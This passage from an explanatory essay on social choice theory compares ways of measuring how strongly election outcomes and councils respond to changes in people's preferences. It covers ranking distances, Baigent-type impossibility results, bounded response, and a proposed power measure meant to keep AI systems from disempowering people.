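| Lukewarm | −0.1 to 0.1 | 50% |

Utility changes by the same amount in all three towns. If each council then moves 2 points of its budget from parks to libraries, the towns are equally responsive per point of utility. Measured per reversed pair, the evenly spread town looks five times as responsive as the lukewarm one, and the polarised town's responsiveness is undefined because nobody there reversed a pair.

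The same thing can happen within one town over time. If residents become more polarised, equal shifts in strength of feeling will reverse fewer pairs, so the council will appear increasingly responsive per reversed pair even if it reacts to residents exactly as before. An analyst who has only rankings can't distinguish this from a real gain in residents' influence.

### Comparisons of artificial elections

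Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Distance Measures Among Elections*, compared six distances between elections. They used the swap distance as the yardstick, after matching voters and renaming options to make it as small as possible. The other five were:

- The discrete distance, which counts the matched voters whose rankings differ.
- The positionwise distance, which counts how many voters put each option in each place, and measures how many places those voters would have to move to turn one election's counts into the other's.
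- A simpler positionwise distance, which adds up the differences between the counts and ignores how far apart the places are.
- The pairwise distance, which compares how many voters prefer each option to each other option.
- The Borda distance, which compares only the options' total Borda scores.

They calculated these distances for all small elections, with three or four options and three to five voters. They also used 340 artificial elections with ten options and 50 voters, the largest size for which they could compute the swap distance within a few weeks. Thirteen statistical models generated these elections. In some models, voters choose their rankings at random. In others, voters and options are points in space and voters prefer the nearest options. The table shows each distance's correlation with the swap distance:

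| | 3 options, 3 voters | 4 options, 5 voters | 10 options, 50 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positionwise | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Simpler positionwise | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Pairwise | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Borda | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Discrete | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The Borda figures are doubtful because Szufa reports a correlation of 0.71 instead of 0.43 for the same 340 elections. The other four figures match.

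If the distances were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.75 would mean that the positionwise distance and the swap distance disagree 23% of the time about which of two differences is larger. This is a rough guide, because the artificial elections come from very different models and the distances may not be normally distributed.

The correlations vary widely between models. Mallows elections, where voters' rankings cluster around a central one, have a correlation of 0.86 for the positionwise distance and 0.84 for the pairwise distance. When voters and options are points on a line, the correlations fall to 0.24 and 0.10. Szufa thinks the pairwise distance does well overall because 120 of the 340 elections in the sample are either Mallows elections or come from the urn model, in which rankings that have already appeared become more likely to appear again.

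The discrete distance has the lowest correlation overall but reaches 0.98 in one model, where voters choose a favourite on a left-right line and rank the other options outwards from it. A measure's performance on a mixed set of elections is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on one kind of society.

### Changes that summaries miss

The positionwise, pairwise and Borda distances compare summaries of elections, so they can miss a change completely. Boehmer and colleagues give examples with six voters and three options:

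- Diverse: each of the six possible rankings has one voter.
- Polarised: three voters rank a, b, c and three rank c, b, a.
- Cyclic: two voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a and two rank c, a, b.

Going from the diverse profile to the polarised one takes at least 4 reversed pairs, but the pairwise distance is 0, because voters split three to three on every pair in both. Going from the diverse profile to the cyclic one takes at least 3 reversed pairs, but the positionwise distance is 0, because each option is in each place twice in both. All three pairs are tied in the diverse profile, but in the cyclic one four of the six voters prefer a to b, four prefer b to c and four prefer c to a.

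Such cases become common as elections grow. With four options and five voters, there are 4,095 elections that differ in more than the names of voters and options. The positionwise distance separates them into only 1,746 groups, the pairwise distance into 513 and the Borda distance into 131.

The summaries still give a lower bound on the swap distance. If the options keep their names, the positionwise distance for a single voter is the Spearman distance. For many voters, it is at most the sum of their Spearman distances, because the voters' actual moves are one way to turn the old counts into the new ones. By Diaconis and Graham's inequality, it is therefore at most twice the number of reversed pairs. If the same people answered a published survey both times and the counts moved by 1,000 places, they must have reversed at least 500 pairs in total.

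### What different elections show about one society

*Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) uses the positionwise distance to place elections on a map, with similar elections close together. The maps include elections with up to 100 options and 100 voters, and take at most a few hours to compute on a desktop computer. The paper cites the distance's correlation of 0.745 with the swap distance as one reason to trust it. That is reasonable for choosing artificial elections to test voting rules on, but the correlation gives less support for using the distance to measure change.

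One reason the measures disagree is that the distance allows the options to be renamed. If 50 voters all share the same ranking of ten options and then all reverse it, they reverse 2,250 pairs in total, but the distance is 0. An analyst who follows one society can keep the names fixed, but the published correlations are for distances that allow renaming.

The 340 elections also include very different patterns of agreement, which makes it easier for two distances to agree about which elections are far apart. A town's preferences in two successive decades are probably more alike, so the correlations within single models, most of which are lower, may be a better guide.

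The comparisons also use only rankings, so they provide no evidence about how often ranking distances and utility distances disagree. For measuring change, they are most useful for showing which summaries lose information. This loss may matter less in practice for the pairwise distance, because Szufa and colleagues found that real elections are rarely close to the polarised extreme. But an analyst who uses the pairwise distance to check whether a diverse society is becoming polarised could find no change.

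### How people judge the distance between rankings

Another way to choose a measure is to ask people which rankings they consider close to their own. Economists call a person's preferences between whole rankings hyperpreferences. Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho (2025), in *Measuring Differences of Opinion*, argue that eliciting hyperpreferences directly isn't feasible, because the number of rankings grows too fast as options are added. Four options have 24 possible rankings, while ten have about 3.6 million.

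They instead derive hyperpreferences from a person's ordinary preferences, using three conditions:

- Independence: a disagreement about two options counts the same wherever it occurs, whatever the rankings agree or disagree on elsewhere.
- Disagreement aversion: if one ranking has all of another's disagreements with the person and some more, the person prefers the ranking with fewer.
- Symmetry: disagreements of the same type about the same two options count equally.

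The resulting measures add up a weight for each disagreement, and the swap distance is a special case. This gives some support to counting reversed pairs, but the independence condition already assumes much of that conclusion, because it excludes choice-based distances, where swapping a and b counts for more if no other option ranks above them. The theorems also apply only to people who meet the conditions, and they don't show whether real people do.

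One of their examples suggests why unequal weights might be necessary. A parent whose child needs specialised medical care ranks four public projects in the order hospital, universities, transport, clean-energy subsidies. The government announces the order transport, hospital, universities, subsidies, which reverses two of the parent's pairs. The order hospital, transport, subsidies, universities would also reverse two pairs, and the Spearman distance is 4 in both cases. But the parent would probably consider the second order much closer to their own, because it keeps the hospital first.

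Researchers can test such judgements without asking anyone to order millions of rankings. They could ask someone who ranks a, b, c, d whether c, d, a, b or d, b, c, a is closer to their own view. The first is closer by the swap distance, with 4 reversed pairs against 5, but the second is closer by the Spearman distance, with 6 places against 8. To test choice-based distances, they could ask someone who ranks a, b, c whether b, a, c or a, c, b is closer. The two are equally close by the swap and Spearman distances, but a, c, b is closer by a choice-based distance if all three options are sometimes available together. The answers would show which changes matter more to one person, but not whether a change matters more to that person than to someone else.

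Measuring how often rankings and utilities disagree requires a panel of people who both rate and rank the same options at two dates. Ratings alone are a partial substitute, because an analyst can derive a ranking from them and calculate both distances. But a derived ranking can't conflict with the ratings it comes from, and people who rate ten options on a ten-point scale will produce many ties. Asking for ratings and rankings separately would let the analyst check whether people rank options in the order they rate them, and how many of the reversed pairs had nearly equal ratings.

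## Dividing the change in outcomes by the change in preferences

The unit in the denominator can decide which of two institutions looks more responsive. In the three-person example, two people rank a first and one ranks b first, so plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, picks a. A rule that picks the option with the highest total utility picks b, by 28 points to 24. X changes the winner under plurality only, and Y changes it under the total-utility rule only:

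| | Before | After X | After Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places for a and b | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Plurality picks | a | b | a |
| Total utility of a and b | 24 and 28 | 23 and 29 | 24 and 20 |
| Total-utility rule picks | b | b | a |

If a new winner counts as an outcome change of 1, the sensitivities are the same as before, but each now belongs to a different rule. Per utility point, plurality has a sensitivity of 1/2 and the total-utility rule 1/8. Per reversed pair, plurality has a sensitivity of 1 and the total-utility rule 1 divided by 0. An analyst who reads 1 divided by 0 as "extremely responsive" will reverse the order the two rules had per utility point.

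The order can also flip without division by zero. Suppose an analyst adds the two measures, counting each reversed pair as 10 utility points. The sum is still a metric on utility vectors. X now has size 12 and Y has size 8, so the sensitivities are 1/12 and 1/8, and the total-utility rule looks more responsive. The order flips whenever a reversed pair counts for more than 6 points.

If both rules face the same change in preferences, the denominators are equal, so the rule whose outcome moved further has the higher sensitivity in any unit. Plurality is more responsive to X and the total-utility rule is more responsive to Y, however large X and Y are. An analyst who could expose two institutions to the same change in preferences would hardly need a unit. But a town's preferences don't change in the same way in two different decades, so comparisons over time depend on the measure.

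To combine several changes, we can either divide the totals or average the separate sensitivities. Over X and Y together, each rule changed its pick once while preferences moved 10 points, so dividing the totals gives both rules a sensitivity of 1/10. Averaging gives plurality 1/4 and the total-utility rule 1/16. Averaging counts a small change as much as a large one, so the rule that responded to the small change gets a higher sensitivity.

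### Nearer preferences and nearer outcomes

Sensitivity would be easier to interpret if a smaller change in preferences never had a larger effect on the outcome than a bigger change, as Baigent's 1987 condition requires. Baigent showed that no rule meets this condition and also respects unanimity and anonymity. Huang proved the same impossibility without anonymity, assuming only that every possible outcome comes from some unanimous profile.

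The short proof given earlier covered a stricter condition, which also compares changes of equal size. Baigent's own version needs at least three people and a slightly longer proof. Under his condition, if profiles P and Q give the same result, every profile strictly nearer to P than Q is must give that result too. Otherwise a smaller change in preferences would move the result while a larger one left it the same. His proof relies on this consequence.

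Suppose that three people get one result when they all hold ranking r and a different result when they all hold ranking s. Let (s, r, r) be the profile in which the first person holds s and the other two hold r.

1. Some unanimous profile (t, t, t) gives the same result as (s, r, r). If t is r, one person's switch from r to s has changed nothing. If t isn't r, the distance from (s, r, r) to (t, t, t) is d(s, t) + 2d(r, t). This is more than d(s, t) + d(r, t), which by the triangle inequality is at least d(r, s). So (r, r, r), at distance d(r, s), is the nearer profile and must give the same result. Either way, one person who departs from unanimity on r changes nothing, whoever it is.
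2. The same argument with r and s exchanged shows that one person who departs from unanimity on s changes nothing. So (s, s, r) gives the same result as (s, s, s).
3. By step 1, (s, r, r) and (r, s, r) give the same result. They are 2d(r, s) apart, and (s, s, r) is only d(r, s) from (s, r, r), so (s, s, r) must give that result as well.

All four profiles from (r, r, r) to (s, s, s) therefore give the same result, which contradicts the assumption. Huang's published proof treats the comparison in step 1 as strict even when t is r, but both distances equal d(r, s) in that case. Step 3 covers it. With four or more people, the argument in step 1 works for each profile along the way, so step 3 is unnecessary.

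Huang also found the only exception for two people, which requires that all different rankings be equally far apart, as under the discrete distance, and that one person's ranking determine the result. With three people, even a dictatorship fails. The result changes if the dictator switches from r to s, but not if the other two people both make that switch, even though the total change in preferences is then twice as large.

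### Why sensitivity can't be constant

Sensitivity also cannot be constant for rules that respect unanimity and produce a ranking. Suppose 100 people all rank three options a, b, c and later all rank them c, b, a. They have reversed 300 pairs in total and the collective ranking has reversed 3, so the sensitivity is 1/100. If it were always 1/100, one person reversing one pair would change the collective ranking by a hundredth of a pair. Rankings can only change by whole pairs, so many individual reversals have no effect and a few have a large one.

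Outcomes that vary continuously avoid this difficulty, but opposing changes in preferences can cancel out. Suppose a council sets the share of its budget spent on parks to the average of the shares that three residents want. If one resident comes to want 30 percentage points more, the share rises by 10 points, a sensitivity of 1/3. If a second resident comes to want 30 points less at the same time, preferences change by 60 points in total but the share stays the same, so the sensitivity is 0.

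Huang proves more generally that, in ordinary continuous spaces, a rule that can reach every outcome meets Baigent's condition only if its sensitivity is constant. No rule from a space with more dimensions to one with fewer can have constant sensitivity, unless it always gives the same outcome. In the example, the residents' wishes vary in three dimensions and the budget share in one. The wishes can therefore change a great deal without changing their average, while a much smaller change in another direction would change it.

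### Comparing changes without adding them up

Eckert and Lane (2002), in *Anonymity, ordinal preference proximity and imposed social choices*, object that adding up distances assumes that different people's changes are comparable, which they find as doubtful as comparing people's utilities. They count one change as larger than another only if both start from the same profile, at least one person's preferences moved further in the first, and nobody's moved less.

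The impossibility becomes stronger. An anonymous rule that meets Baigent's condition on this reading gives the same outcome for every profile. To see why, take a profile in which one person holds r and another holds s, and compare two changes:

- Copying: the first person switches to s.
- Exchange: the first person switches to s and the second switches to r.

The first person's preferences change by the same amount whether they copy the second person's preferences or the two exchange preferences. The exchange also changes the second person's preferences, so it is the larger change. Under an anonymous rule the exchange can't alter the outcome, so by Baigent's condition copying can't alter it either.

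Any other switch from p to q can be made in two steps. The person first copies another person's ranking z, then switches from z to q. The second step is the reverse of a switch in which someone with ranking q copies z, so it doesn't change the outcome either. Any profile can be turned into any other through a series of such switches, so the outcome is the same for every profile.

X is a case of copying, because it gives the first person the second person's ranking. It reverses one pair and changes the plurality winner, so plurality's sensitivity to it is 1 per reversed pair. If the two people had exchanged rankings instead, they would have reversed two pairs and *a* would still have won.

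Normalising utilities better doesn't help, because the proof doesn't rely on comparing the sizes of different people's changes. It also works for any kind of preference or outcome. So if people have any influence under an anonymous rule, the outcome will respond less to some change in preferences than to a smaller one.

The exchange arguably isn't a change in what the public wants, so Eckert reformulated the condition to respect anonymity. The new version still conflicts with a very weak requirement about compensation for pivotal changes. This requirement seems to mean that when one person's switch alters the outcome, other people's switches can sometimes make up for it.

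A majority vote shows that exchanges aren't the only difficulty. Suppose 51 of 100 voters prefer a and 49 prefer b. If two of a's supporters switch, b wins. If all 49 of b's supporters switch to a instead, the distribution of preferences changes much more, but a still wins. The outcome shouldn't change in the second case, since the voters have moved towards the option that was already winning.

Sensitivity can be constant for some outcomes if we measure the change in preferences with a distribution distance. Suppose a town of 1,000 residents divides its budget between the park, the library and the pool in proportion to how many residents rank each first. An analyst measures the change in preferences by the smallest number of residents who could have changed their favourite, given the totals before and after. Every net switch moves a thousandth of the budget, whichever options it involves,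 because the budget rule and the measure both depend only on first choices. This doesn't work for decisions that the town can't divide, such as where to put a single hospital.

### Small changes with large effects

Baigent's condition compares the effects of two changes. A weaker condition limits only the effect of the smallest possible change. *Bounded response of aggregated preferences* (Muto and Sato, 2016) requires that when one person makes the smallest possible change to their ranking, the collective ranking changes by the smallest possible amount or not at all. With four or more options, only a dictatorship satisfies both this requirement and one other weak condition.

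*An impossibility under bounded response of social choice functions* (Muto and Sato, 2016) studies a counterpart of this requirement for rules that pick a single option. When one person swaps two neighbouring options, the new winner must be the old winner or an option next to it in that person's original ranking. This caps sensitivity at one place per reversed pair. Both the swap and the change of winner are measured on that person's ranking, so nobody has to compare people. A rule is efficient if it never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one. With three or more options, the only efficient rules that meet the cap are dictatorships.

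Their example of a failure is the Borda rule. Suppose one person ranks b, c, a and another ranks a, b, c. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, b has 3 points, a has 2 and c has 1. The first person then swaps c and a, which gives b, a, c. Now a and b tie on 3 points, and a wins if the rule breaks ties in its favour. The smallest possible change in preferences has then moved the winner from the top of that person's original ranking to the bottom.

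Plurality fails in a more familiar way. Two voters rank b first, two rank c first, and b wins the tie. If a voter who ranks b, a, c moves a to the top, c wins with two votes against one each for a and b. By reversing one pair, the voter has changed the winner from their first choice to their last.

The impossibility doesn't hold for some kinds of options. Suppose the options lie on a line, as tax rates do, and each person likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Muto and Sato construct a rule for four such options that is efficient, meets the cap and isn't a dictatorship. For an odd number of people, picking the median favourite also works. A person's top two rates are neighbours on the line, so swapping them moves the median by at most one step. An analyst can therefore expect sensitivities to be steadier for tax rates than for a list of parties.

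Muto and Sato also show why efficiency is necessary. They describe a rule for three people and four options that meets the cap and respects unanimity:

- If all three people have the same favourite, it wins.
- If exactly two share a favourite, the third person's favourite wins.
- If all three have different favourites, the remaining option wins.

Suppose two people favour a and the third favours b, and the rule picks b. One of a's supporters then swaps a and b, and the rule picks a. Option b gained support but lost, yet the sensitivity is 1 per reversed pair, the same as for X under plurality. Sensitivity as defined so far doesn't record the direction of the change, so an analyst who uses it to measure influence has to check separately that outcomes moved towards what people came to want, for example by giving a minus sign to cases like this one.

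Duddy and Piggins (2009) did build direction into the proximity condition mentioned earlier. In *Proximity by Numbers*, they suppose that each member of a group chooses a number and a rule combines these into a group number. If everyone moves closer to one member's number, the group number must not move away from it. Among the rules they studied, only dictatorships meet this condition. A dictatorship meets it because the group number is one person's number, which moves closer when everyone's does.

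An average fails because it can move away from one person's preference even when everyone else's moves closer to it, if someone crosses to the other side. Suppose three residents want to spend 40%, 50% and 60% of the budget on parks, and the first and third both change to 58%. Each of them is now closer to the resident who wants 50%, but the average has risen from 50% to about 55%, and the median from 50% to 58%.

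Duddy and Piggins (2011) extend the result to rules that rank options and meet a version of the Pareto criterion, which roughly requires society to prefer whatever everyone prefers. They leave open whether the condition is unattractive, another condition must be dropped, or the intuition behind the condition needs different axioms. The budget example supports the first conclusion, because two of the three residents now agree on 58%, and a council that moves towards them is doing what most of its residents want.

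### Is the condition reasonable?

Huang raised a similar doubt about Baigent's condition. It was meant to ensure that small changes in preferences don't have large effects, but it also implies that large changes never have small effects. Ordinary continuity doesn't imply this, and neither does common sense, as the majority vote where 49 voters switch to a shows. Huang adds that a principle of rational choice shouldn't depend on a measure of distance between profiles, because there is no such measure that everyone must accept.

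Huang instead proposes comparing changes person by person. If every person's preferences moved further in one change than in another, the result must move at least as far in the first. Huang calls this condition weaker but clearly rational. It avoids summing over people, and a dictatorship satisfies it, but averaging does not. Suppose two residents both want to spend 50% on parks. If one moves to 60% and the other to 40%, the average stays at 50%. If both move to 51%, the average rises by one point. Each resident moved ten times as far in the first change, but the average moved only in the second.

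A distance measures only how far people's preferences moved, and they can move in directions that cancel or that favour the existing outcome. The problem therefore doesn't come from adding up distances. Uneven responses to changes of the same size aren't a flaw in the rules, because a good rule should respond that way. But an analyst still has to choose which changes to include in the denominator.

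### Average and highest sensitivity

Uneven sensitivity can be summarized by its average or its maximum. The three-person example has six smallest changes, because each person can swap their top two options or their bottom two. Under plurality, two of the six change the winner, since either of a's supporters can do so by swapping a and b. If the first person is a dictator, only one does. The average sensitivity per reversed pair is therefore 1/3 for plurality and 1/6 for the dictatorship. The maximum is 1 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them.

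In a large population, averaging over the smallest changes can favour dictatorship over majority voting. Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents prefer a to b. In a majority vote, no single resident's switch alters the outcome, so the average sensitivity to single switches is 0. If one resident decides everything, only that resident's switch alters the outcome, so the average is 1/1,000.

Larger shifts reverse the comparison. Suppose some of a's supporters, picked at random, switch to b, and the dictator is one of a's supporters:

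| Residents who switch | Chance that the outcome changes: majority vote | Chance that the outcome changes: dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 8% |
| 200 | 100% | 33% |

The dictatorship's expected sensitivity per switch is 1/600 in both rows, while the majority vote's is 0 in the first row and 1/200 in the second. An analyst who averages therefore has to say which sizes of change are likely, just as a choice-based distance requires saying which feasible sets are likely. Shifts as large as those the town has seen over a decade are a better basis than single switches, but they too come from the analyst's sample.

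### The smallest change that alters the outcome

We can start from the outcome and find the smallest change in preferences that would have altered it, rather than start from a change and measure its effect. This excludes changes that cancel out or reinforce the winner, because they are never the smallest that would alter the outcome.

Dividing by the change in preferences still requires choosing a unit for that change. Under plurality, the winner changes from a to b once the first person's utility for b rises just above their utility for a, which takes a little over 1 utility point and reverses one pair in their ranking. Under the total-utility rule, b leads by 4 points, so a change of a little over 4 points is enough to change the winner. This needs no reversals, since the first person's utility for b could fall from 9 to 4.9 without changing their ranking.

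| Smallest change that alters the winner | Utility points | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | just over 1 | 1 |
| Total-utility rule | just over 4 | 0 |

Measured in points, the winner is easier to change under plurality. Measured in reversed pairs, it is easier to change under the total-utility rule.

The unit matters less when every change is of the same kind, such as a switch from a to b, because we can then count people. But if we count only the fewest switches that can change the outcome, a dictatorship looks highly responsive, since one person's switch is enough, while a majority vote with 600 supporters of a needs 101. We can correct for this by also counting how many of a's supporters must switch to guarantee a different outcome, no matter which of them switch.

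| Switches from a to b | Enough if the right people switch | Enough whoever switches |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 101 | 101 |
| One of a's supporters decides | 1 | 600 |

With two options and an anonymous rule, the two numbers are always equal, so the gap between them shows how unequally influence is spread. An analyst can define the gap without knowing who the dictator is, but measuring it would require evidence about what happens when different groups switch.

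These numbers also depend on how popular the present outcome is. If 950 residents prefer a, 451 would have to switch to change the outcome, but their agreement doesn't make the town less democratic. A comparison over time should therefore hold the starting split fixed. If the split was 600 to 400 in both decades, and the number of switches needed to guarantee a change in outcome, regardless of who switches, rose from 101 to 300, the residents have lost influence.

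Nobody can directly observe the smallest change in preferences that would change the outcome, but past shifts put limits on it. Suppose 80 residents switched from a to b and the council kept a, then another 120 switched and the council adopted b. If nothing else affected the council, between 81 and 200 switches were needed. The limits are very wide in a town where preferences hardly ever change. If the council never adopts b however many people switch, the smallest change doesn't exist, which is a clearer sign of lost influence than a ratio of 0 to 0.

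### Counting attainable goals instead

It is also possible to measure people's power without measuring how far their preferences moved. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* does so in order to give AI systems an objective that would discourage them from disempowering people. It avoids relying on people's actual goals, because these change and are hard to identify. It asks how many possible goals a person could attain if they had them. In the version that the paper favours,

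individual power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of attaining the goal)²

The chance of attaining a goal is lower if the goal takes longer to reach, and it depends on a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal. The measure is in bits, and a person who can bring about any one of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits. Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable control, so a choice between two certain outcomes scores higher than a choice between two coin tosses.

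This measure handles disappearing options, on which the choice-based distances failed. Suppose a resident can choose a park, a library or a pool, but the park is available only with probability q. The resident's power is log₂(2 + q²), which falls from 1.58 bits to about 1 bit as q falls from 1 to 0.01.

Applied to voting, the measure can distinguish a majority vote from a dictatorship. Take three people, two options and one goal for each option, and assume that the other two people are equally likely to want either. Under majority voting, each person has a 3/4 chance of getting what they want, so the sum is 2 × 9/16 = 1.125, which is 0.17 bits. If one person decides, that person has 1 bit. The other two have a chance of 1/2 for either goal and a power of −1 bit. (The full measure always includes a goal that is already met, which keeps individual power from being negative.)

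The paper combines each person's power into one score, −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × power), where ξ sets how much weight the least powerful get. With ξ = 1, majority voting scores −1.4 and the dictatorship scores −2.2.

The difference almost vanishes in a town of 1,001 people. A single voter has a 51.3% chance of getting what they want, compared with 50% for a dictator's subject, and their combined scores are −10.90 and −10.97. The scores are close because the measure evaluates people one at a time, and majority voting gives the public a lot of power collectively but each member very little. The paper also mentions measuring a group's capability to attain shared goals. By that measure, any 501 residents acting together have 1 bit under majority voting, while 501 residents who don't include the dictator have −1 bit under a dictatorship.

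The measure requires a list of goals instead of a distance between preferences, and the list brings back some of the earlier problems. If it includes two possible parks instead of one, the resident who can choose anything has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power instead of 1.58. Losing the park and losing the library reduce power equally when the list has one park, but when it has two, losing both parks removes 1 bit and losing the library removes 0.42. The combined score also requires an interpersonal comparison, because it treats one person's bit as equal to another's.

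Another drawback of leaving out people's actual wishes is that the chance to build a casino nobody wants counts as much as the chance to build a library everybody wants. A council could take away the library option and allow the casino without changing any resident's measured power. The paper suggests a compromise in which an AI system learns about people's goals and weights each possible goal by how likely the person is to hold it. The measure would then reflect preferences, but the analyst still wouldn't have to say how far apart two sets of preferences are.
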